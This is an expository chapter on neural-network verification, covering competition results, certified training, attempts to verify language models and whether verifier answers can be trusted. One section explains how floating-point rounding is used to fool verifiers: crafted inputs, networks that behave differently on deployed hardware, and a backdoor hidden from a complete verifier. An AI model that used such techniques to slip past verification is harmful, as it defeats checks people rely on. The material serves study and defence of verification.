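*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) treats the whole verification problem as a two-player game. The aim is to find an image's maximum safe radius, which is its distance from the nearest image that the network misclassifies. The first player picks a feature (a group of pixels), and the second changes the image within that feature by a fixed step. The second player tries to reach a misclassified image as close to the original as possible.

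The value of the game is the safe radius, up to a bounded error, if the first player cooperates. If the first player resists, it measures whether restricting an attacker to certain features can prevent a nearby misclassification.

MCTS plays out sequences of changes to the image. Any misclassified image it finds is a real counterexample, so its distance from the original is an upper bound on the radius. A* provides lower bounds for the cooperative game, and alpha-beta pruning does so for the competitive one. The gap between the upper and lower bounds narrows as the search continues.

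The players can reach only a finite grid of images, so the guarantee must also cover the images between grid points. Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In the two-input example, L is 2 if the change in the input is measured as the larger of the changes in the two inputs. A grid with spacing 0.4 has 36 points, the network's output is at most 2 at all of them, and every other input is within 0.2 of a grid point. The output is therefore at most 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 everywhere, which proves the property again.

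The same spacing would need 7,776 points for five inputs and 6^784 for a digit image of 784 pixels. Searching the game avoids visiting every point, but the lower bounds must still cover all of them. The proof also depends on a valid Lipschitz constant, and a tight one is hard to estimate.

### Thousands of cases at once, and when the search stalls

The cases in a branch-and-bound search share the same weights and differ only in their ranges and splits. A graphics processor can therefore bound thousands of them together with large matrix multiplications, which is hard to do with a linear-programming solver. On the Base classifier, a verifier that used linear programs and BaBSR averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds per query. β-CROWN with the same branching rule averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, or about 5,000 times as many per second. The two ran on different hardware, so the algorithm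 accounts for only part of the speedup.

The convex relaxation barrier still limits each case, but splitting the problem into many cases can overcome it. On a digit classifier trained on attacked images, Wang and colleagues used branch and bound to verify 70.5% of the test images in an average of 21 seconds each. PRIMA, a multi-neuron relaxation, verified 44.5% in 136 seconds each.

If no cases close, the number of open cases doubles with each level of splitting, so a tool that runs a thousand times faster can split only about ten levels deeper. Each split replaces one open case with two, so the number of open cases falls only if the tool closes more than one of the two on average. The bound for the whole query is the worst bound among the open cases. In the example, it stayed at 3 after the first split, even though one of the two cases had closed.

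When a search is going badly, the overall bound stops improving while the number of open cases keeps growing. The tool eventually reaches its time limit, or a cap on open cases set to limit memory use, and returns "unknown". The last overall bound is still valid, so it proves a weaker property.

More time seldom helps such a search finish, but a better bound in each case can. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. With relaxed clipping, it completed the proof in 58 hours with 2.6 billion cases, and with complete clipping, it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. For a still larger range, it finished within three days only with complete clipping.

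## How large a network can be verified

α,β-CROWN needed 22 hours for its proof about the small quadrotor controller, yet it has proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases) in under ten seconds. No single number of parameters separates the networks that tools can verify from those they can't, because the difficulty also depends on the question and on the kind of network.

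### What the competition measures

The broadest evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all the tools themselves. The person who proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query. The limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows six queries of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes.

Teams choose between three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The other two have fewer virtual processors and a single graphics processor with 16 or 24 GB of memory. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used the 24 GB machine. The results therefore show what a tool can do in seconds or minutes on modest hardware, and a laboratory with more machines and more time could verify larger networks.

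The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scores. Tools get no extra points for speed if they answer within the time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the regular track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the track's 3,373 queries, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, the baseline that only runs an attack and then bound propagation, settled 1,551. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Most of the false properties in the competition were thus easy to refute, and the more elaborate methods were mainly needed for proofs.

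These totals are weak evidence about large networks, because almost a third of the queries came from safeNLP, whose classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. More than half of SuperSimple's answers were on that benchmark. On the other benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the queries and SuperSimple 32%.

α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsettled or, in one case, answered incorrectly. It settled everything in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and 190 of the 209 failures came from just five, all of them image classifiers. In the extended track, it settled all 245 queries, but only 91 of those answers were proofs.

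According to Kaulen and colleagues, seven tools entered the competition in 2025, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years. This growth doesn't show that the largest verifiable network has grown at the same rate. A benchmark joins the regular track when at least half of the participants vote for it, and the largest network in 2026 came from a benchmark first proposed in 2022. The organisers would like future editions to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

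### Two benchmarks that reverse the expected order

That largest network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 queries, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each, close to the average limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved the 15 that α,β-CROWN had proved quickly.

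The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so VGG16 is roughly 2,000 times as large. The transformers classify small colour photographs. To prove a property, a verifier must show that the label stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255, one step of brightness. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

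Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, typically in about a second each, but nobody has confirmed its additional answers. The organisers accept an answer of "holds" unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images on which their attacks succeeded. ACT also proved only 35 properties on a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The figure of 123 is therefore a safer measure of what tools can prove about these transformers.

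VGG16's structure helps explain the reversal. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs. All the others keep a single known value. The affected area widens in later layers, but if the change is small, the inputs to most ReLUs stay on one side of zero, and the verifier doesn't need to split those ReLUs.

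VGG16's parameter count is also a poor guide to its number of ReLUs. Close to 90% of the parameters are in the last three layers, which contain only about 8,000 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. The convolutional layers contain the rest of the ReLUs but few of the parameters, because each filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. VGG16 has nearly four times as many ReLUs as AlphaGo Zero's smaller network.

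In the vision transformers, a change to every pixel affects every patch of the image from the start, and attention then combines each patch with all the others. Few of the products and softmax weights that the verifier must bound become fixed, however small the network is.

### What makes a query hard

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor, proved nothing on any of them.

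| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
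| Moving camera (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Two-level lattices (TLL) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends more on how many of its neurons are unstable than on how many it has in total. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting networks to make more neurons unstable. The rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, but SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

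The size of the input set also matters, and it depends on how many inputs can vary and how far. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a tool can divide the whole input square into small pieces. α,β-CROWN took less than eight seconds on even the largest of these networks. They are also easier to verify than one would expect from their 67 million parameters, because many of their weights are zero. MetaRoom has thousands of inputs, but its queries cover only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so the pixels barely change.

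By contrast, Ladner and colleagues list the controller benchmark's network at just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. In each query, the stability condition must hold throughout a ring-shaped region of states, rather than in a small neighbourhood of one state.

Depth also loosens the bounds. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, because deeper and wider ones would have been too difficult to verify. But the CIFAR-100 classifiers have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, so depth alone does not prevent verification when the operations are simple.

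The type of operation a network uses can matter more for verification than any of these numbers. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a tiny change to an input near zero can flip the output. No tool proved any property of these networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and left nine undecided. Judging by the order of the queries, eight of those nine involved the smallest perturbation, where a proof would be most plausible.

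The choice of normalisation also affects how hard a network is to verify. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input. The ViT networks use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, so they are easier to bound than standard transformers of the same size.

The last factor is the margin, which is how far the property is from failing. Suppose the correct label always scores at least 0.5 above the others. If the bounds are too loose by 0.4, the proof succeeds at once, but if they are too loose by 0.6, the tool has to split. The TinyImageNet benchmark uses one network for all its queries, but α,β-CROWN's proofs there took from less than a second to more than 50 seconds, depending on the image.

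### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

The people who proposed the benchmarks chose both the networks and the queries, partly to fit the time limits, so a success rate of 94% is not the chance of verifying a network taken from practice.

Some of these choices made the queries harder. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify. This is why SuperSimple has no proofs on either benchmark, so its zero does not mean that bound propagation fails on every image. The ViT proposers also removed images that a method similar to CROWN could easily verify, and images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a failure. The remaining images are borderline cases, probably including some with counterexamples that the attack missed.

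Other choices made the networks smaller. The CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only two of the four models from its 2022 version. An object-detection benchmark uses a modified version of the YOLO detector with a much smaller network at its core. Its properties are also mild, since the detector passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, but this is little evidence about the full detector.

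Time limits also directly influence the selection. The CORA benchmark rewards fast verification, with an average limit of 30 seconds per query. Its classifiers have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs, and left 28 of the 180 queries undecided. A longer limit might have settled some of them, but these results don't show how many.

The competition is therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting whether one will succeed on a new network. Someone with a new network can learn more by running a fast bounding method on a sample of realistic queries and counting the neurons that remain unstable.

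### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also choose how to train the network, and some training methods make later proofs much easier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Interval-bound training calculates the loss for a whole box of images:

1. Draw a box of radius ε around a training image.
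2. Use interval arithmetic to compute a range for each label's score.
3. Give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest.
4. Compute the loss for these scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

A low loss in step 4 means that interval arithmetic proves, or nearly proves, that every input in the box gets the correct label. Large weights widen the ranges, so training favours weights that keep them narrow. Narrow ranges leave fewer unstable neurons for a verifier to split later.

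However, training also penalises robust networks whose interval bounds are loose. Some functions have no network with tight enough bounds, as the earlier results on interval arithmetic showed, so this penalty can exclude useful classifiers.

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), reduces the penalty by mixing two losses:

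(1 − w) × loss on an attacked image + w × worst-case interval loss.

The attacked image is a real input on which the network does badly, but its loss usually underestimates the worst case, while the interval loss overestimates it. The total loss multiplies the interval loss by a weight w, between 0 and 1, and the attack loss by 1 − w. In an invented example where the attack loss is 0.3 and the interval loss is 3.0, setting w = 0.1 gives a total of 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57, so the interval loss contributes about half the total even with a small weight.

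Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers in the competition's certified-training benchmark. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the label.

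| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

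These networks are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. The first network in the table gets about 84% right, and the network trained for a radius of 8/255 gets 57%. A developer who wants guarantees over a larger radius has to accept many more mistakes on unmodified images.

The two networks for a radius of 2/255 also show how slow verification can hide an improvement. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower than the narrow one's, but the tool ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images. If the wide network were robust on all of those images, its true figure would be 74.61%, while the narrow network could reach at most 72.62%. We therefore can't tell from the proofs completed so far which network is more robust.

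Fewer queries timed out at the larger radius of 8/255, even though each query covers a much larger box. A likely reason is that training for a larger radius favors tight bounds more strongly. The resulting networks are easier to verify but much less accurate.

The competition used 60 queries from these six classifiers. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had previously taken on them, and included 18 on which it had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. Even networks trained for verification can therefore need full branch and bound.

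### Language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16, so its size alone would not rule out verification. The harder problem is choosing a set of inputs that is both meaningful and possible to bound.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A natural property to verify would cover every sequence of up to n tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of such sequences grows exponentially with n, and that a sound verifier may have to try them all if it can only run the model and observe its outputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

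This argument applies to verifiers that treat the model as a black box. A tool that reads the weights can bound the model's output on many inputs at once, but it needs a compact description of those inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends structured sets, such as all the strings that follow a simple grammar. The paper also argues against the common alternative of limiting how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. Such a limit is based on distance between embeddings, which need not match differences between strings, and it becomes looser with every layer. It also prevents attention from focusing sharply on one token, which the model may need to do to carry out an algorithm.

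Most existing tools instead start with one piece of text and let its embeddings vary slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets up such queries and uses CORA's zonotopes to enclose the model's outputs. The method is sound but incomplete, and its proofs have the same embedding gap as those for safeNLP.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a narrower query to GPT-2 itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which calculations inside a network produce its behaviour, and often base their claims on a single input. The paper checks whether a finding about attention holds throughout a small neighbourhood of that input.

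Attention is again the difficulty, because it multiplies quantities that depend on the input. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries. If each entry has its own noise term, multiplying out the score gives 768 × 768, or about 590,000, combinations. A full polynomial zonotope would have to store them all for every score. The paper's method computes bounds directly from the score's formula without listing the combinations, which reduces the time to about one second per sample.

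The experiments on GPT-2's first attention layer used 480 queries, covering five inputs, 12 attention heads and eight positions in the text. CROWN gave tighter bounds than interval arithmetic on smaller models but looser bounds on GPT-2, so a method's ranking on small networks may not carry over to larger ones. The paper extends the approach to the second layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, a larger version whose vectors have 1,024 entries.

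These proofs cover parts of a real language model, which is a significant step up in size. But GPT-2 has 12 layers and its medium version has 24, and a bound on attention in the first two layers does not limit which token the model finally produces. The result therefore supports claims about how the model works more than about what it will do.

NeuralSAT's developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, are working with Thanh Le towards verifying whole models. Their *ZonoGPT* (2026) proposes a new abstract domain, a way to represent sets of values as they pass through a network, for verifying large GPT models. None of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition used a GPT model, so the competition did not independently test the method.

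### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Unlike a proof of local robustness, the bound covers all of the model's possible inputs, but it allows some answers to be wrong and does not identify every input on which the model fails.

The models in the study are small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With numbers from 0 to 63 and K = 4, this takes 64^4 runs (about 16.8 million), and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. The proof is exact but too long to be practical for larger problems.

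A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. Suppose attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight. A program can then calculate from the model's matrices how strongly attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the rest of the model copies. It can group many inputs and use the worst case in each group, without running the model on each input. If the explanation misses part of what the model does, the program must assume that part has the worst possible effect, which lowers the accuracy it can prove.

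Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 models trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the model allowed a better bound for a given proof length. The main obstacle was noise in the weights with no apparent structure. Each error from this noise may be tiny in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where all the errors add up in the same harmful direction, so their combined effect grows from one part of the model to the next.

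Later work extended the idea to other small models. In *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied transformers that add numbers and keep the remainder after division. They bounded the ReLU layer without checking every combination of inputs, by treating the sum over its neurons as an approximation to an integral. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the team trained.

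A threefold reduction is small, and the tasks have exact definitions and simple known solutions. Compact proofs about a general language model would require a precise account of nearly everything the model does that affects the property. Automated tools might help find such an account, but these experiments do not show that a short one exists for models trained on ordinary text.

### The distance to frontier models

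Leading laboratories generally don't publish the sizes of their models, but open models give an idea of the scale. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers on which the best tools still fail on many queries. The vision transformers are the closer comparison, because large language models also rely on attention.

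Faster hardware could close part of this gap, since bound propagation uses much the same matrix operations as running the network. But it would not tighten the bounds, which can become too loose to be useful after a few layers, and a trillion-parameter model has many more layers than the networks in the ViT benchmark. Developers could train a model to have tighter bounds, but the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this might make it much less capable.

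The properties to be verified are also very different. A typical competition query concerns one run of a classifier on inputs close to a single image. A chatbot runs its model 500 times to write a 500-token reply, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof that the reply is harmless would have to cover every continuation the model might choose for every prompt in the set. It would also need a formal definition of "harmless", which is still missing.

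The proofs in the safeNLP benchmark cover a small classifier that could screen a chatbot's inputs. A developer can verify such a filter today, but the proof does not establish what the chatbot's language model will write.

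## Whether the verifier's answer can be trusted

A "violated" answer comes with an input to check, but a "holds" answer normally comes with no evidence and can be wrong. The verifier may have a bug or parse the query incorrectly. It may also treat the network's arithmetic as exact when the network rounds. Even a verifier that accounts for rounding can be wrong if the deployed hardware adds the same numbers in a different order.

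### Bugs and misread queries

*SoundnessBench* tested verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, although all three implement methods that are sound in theory. The test networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers, with sigmoid and tanh activations as well as ReLU, because a tool can handle one operation correctly and another incorrectly.

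A misread query leads to a correct proof of the wrong statement. A robustness query, for instance, joins the conditions for the other labels with "or". If a parser reads "and" instead, the tool searches only for inputs on which every other label scores at least as high as the correct one, so it can return "holds" for a network that mistakes one label for another. VNN-LIB 1.0 had dialects partly because every team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 comes with parsers for several programming languages. That should remove most of the differences, though a bug in a shared parser would affect every tool that uses it.

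### Networks that round

Computers store most real numbers approximately and round after each operation. In single precision, a common format for networks, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. The order of the operations therefore matters:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

One layer of a network can add up thousands of products, and software libraries choose an order that runs fast.

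Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small errors into false verdicts. Their main target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. It is complete in exact arithmetic, but it relies on Gurobi, which rounds. The attack has three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. At a brightness lower by less than a ten-millionth, the verifier no longer claims robustness.
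2. Use the verifier to find the image in the allowed box on which the network comes closest to a mistake.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel each time. Stay inside the box and keep the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake.

The researchers tried this on 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs, with five ways of computing convolutions in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 attempts, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Half of the attempts against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, succeeded, compared with about a fifth of those against the other four methods.

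The researchers deliberately moved each image to a point where the proof had almost no margin. Few ordinary photographs are at such points, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs were wrong. But an attacker who chooses the input can choose one of these points. A policy network has the same weakness in any position where two moves have nearly equal scores.

CROWN's loose bounds gave some protection, because it can prove robustness only when there is enough margin. It did so for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. To make CROWN certify a wrong answer, Jia and Rinard had to design both the network and the input. They set the bias of one ReLU, u, so that its input comes right up to zero on X but never above it. The network's two label scores are u and 0.0000001. CROWN calculates that u is always 0, so the second label always wins. When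 the network runs, rounding lifts u above 0.0000001 and the label changes. This worked on all five implementations. Extra layers can multiply the scores by ten million and cap them, so that the output looks ordinary.

Verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee that the claim is correct. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because no known limit on the verifier's error justifies the size of the reduction, and a designer can make a network amplify rounding errors as much as they like. A user therefore cannot rely on such a margin for a network from an untrusted supplier. If the user trained the network, a generous margin makes an accidental failure less likely but does not prove the claim.

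Dániel Zombori and colleagues attacked the same verifier in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks with weights of very different sizes, so that a small number that decides the output is lost to rounding when the solver adds it to a large one. They also showed how to add a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers different behaviour, to an existing network without the verifier detecting it. As a defence, they proposed changing the weights very slightly before verification.

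A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argue that this is not enough, because it bounds the exact output, while the user needs bounds on the output that the deployed hardware computes. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts 10^8 from 10^8 first and then adds 1 never has to round, so both its bounds are 1. Hardware that uses the other order produces 0. Later layers can use that 0 or 1 as a switch, so that the network behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the deployed hardware. The researchers built such networks to detect the order and precision of the deployed arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

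Every remedy has limits. Computing with exact fractions would remove the solver's rounding errors, but it is slow, and the proof would apply to a network run in exact arithmetic, which no common library uses. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all its results there. Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 verification problems written in plain C and tests eight general software verifiers on them. The largest network in these problems has 170,000 parameters.

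Quantisation can remove the problem. Suppose every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Then each product, and therefore each exact sum, is a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.0039. If the hardware's error is always below 0.001, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. Jia and Rinard state the general condition that the step between possible results must exceed twice the largest error. Researchers know much less about training and verifying quantised networks than about ordinary ones.

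### When is a counterexample real?

Rounding also affects "violated" answers, since a claimed counterexample may lie so close to the boundary that it violates the property on one machine but not on another. The competition used to allow a small tolerance, so an input could count as a counterexample without violating the property. In the example network from earlier sections, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 2, so the property "y stays below 2.00005" is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x1 = 1 would still pass as a counterexample, because its output of 2 is 0.00005 below the limit. The organisers could then have had to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same query.

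In 2026 they checked the inputs exactly, so a point even slightly outside X no longer counted. They ran each input on a CPU with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks. If the output met the query's conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct, and other tools could be penalized for answering "holds". If the output missed the conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not be used to penalize other tools.

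The new rule protects correct proofs from false counterexamples, but two contradictory answers to the same query can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, because the reference program also rounds, a borderline counterexample may not hold when checked with other software.

### Wrong answers in 2026

In the regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as faulty. Like NeuralSAT's count of 94, these counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples.

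| Tool | Faulty answers | Where | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 on safeNLP | Bug in the code that outputs counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | None |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 | None |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | None |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | None |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generator (cGAN) | Bases "holds" on samples |
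| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | None |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | None |

Agate's alarming total is weak evidence against its proofs, because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers credited none of them.

SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and answers "holds" if none of the outputs it finds is forbidden. This is testing, and the tool's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On ACAS Xu, it earned points for 115 proofs and had no penalties. Under the scoring rules, a false "holds" can be detected only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a lack of penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound.

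SoundnessBench should make false proofs easier to catch. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof exposed a bug, but a tool could pass by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks. Some of the properties seem to be true, since five tools each earned credit for 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the other 46 and received its penalty on the last one. SuperSimple's standard attack found none, which suggests the counterexamples were well hidden. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future, so in 2026 even a planted counterexample apparently counted only if some tool found it.

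### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines most of the methods from the earlier sections, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It finished second in the regular track with no penalties and first on SoundnessBench.

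Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples need little trust, because the organisers ran each one. Its 1,947 proofs are harder to judge. Vibecheck did not earn credit for more proofs than α,β-CROWN, the strongest established tool, on any benchmark in the regular track, so its proof counts are not suspiciously high. On at least 22 queries, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck found none. A careless prover could have wrongly answered "holds" on these and been penalised, but Vibecheck received no such penalty.

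That is a small test, however. Vibecheck found counterexamples to most of the false properties itself, and those cases don't test whether its proof code would have made a mistake. Agreement with α,β-CROWN is not fully independent evidence either, because both tools use the same kinds of bounds and may ignore the same rounding errors. The competition shows that an AI system can help two people build a fast and capable verifier, but not that the verifier is sound. The same caution applies to tools that people wrote by hand.

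### Proof certificates

A verifier can also support an answer of "holds" with a proof certificate that another program can check. The certificate records the cases into which the verifier split the query and why each contains no counterexample.

Within a case, all the constraints are linear. By Farkas' lemma, if they have no solution, they can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to give an obvious contradiction. (Only the multipliers for equations can be negative.) The certificate only has to list the multipliers.

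Take the example network again and the property that y stays below 2.5. A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5. In the case where both ReLUs are active, y = 2x1, and every input satisfies x1 ≤ 1. The verifier combines them as follows:

1. Write y ≥ 2.5 as y − 2.5 ≥ 0.
2. Multiply x1 ≤ 1 by 2, which gives 2 − 2x1 ≥ 0.
3. Add the two: y − 2x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.
4. Since y − 2x1 is 0, this becomes −0.5 ≥ 0, or 0 ≥ 0.5.

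No input can satisfy this, so the case is closed. The full certificate covers the three cases that branch and bound produced:

| Case | Known about y | Bounds to add to y ≥ 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | ½ × (x1 ≤ 1) and ½ × (x2 ≥ −1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| Both active | y = 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

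The checker repeats these sums and confirms that the cases cover every input. In the top row, it must also confirm the bound on y. This bound is valid only because x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2, so the certificate must justify that range too.

The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and they need not be exact. Suppose rounding turned the 2 in the worked case into 1.9999999. The sum would then be 0.0000001·x1 − 0.5000001 ≥ 0. Since x1 is at most 1, the left side is at most −0.5, which is still a contradiction. A checker that uses exact fractions can therefore confirm a proof that a solver found with rounded arithmetic.

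Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They report that the method produced a proof in almost all cases on ACAS Xu networks and added little to the running time. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, worked on the same problem with Matthew Dwyer in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025).

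The checker is also a program and can have errors of its own. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. Researchers use the same approach for mechanised proofs of search code.

### What a certificate costs

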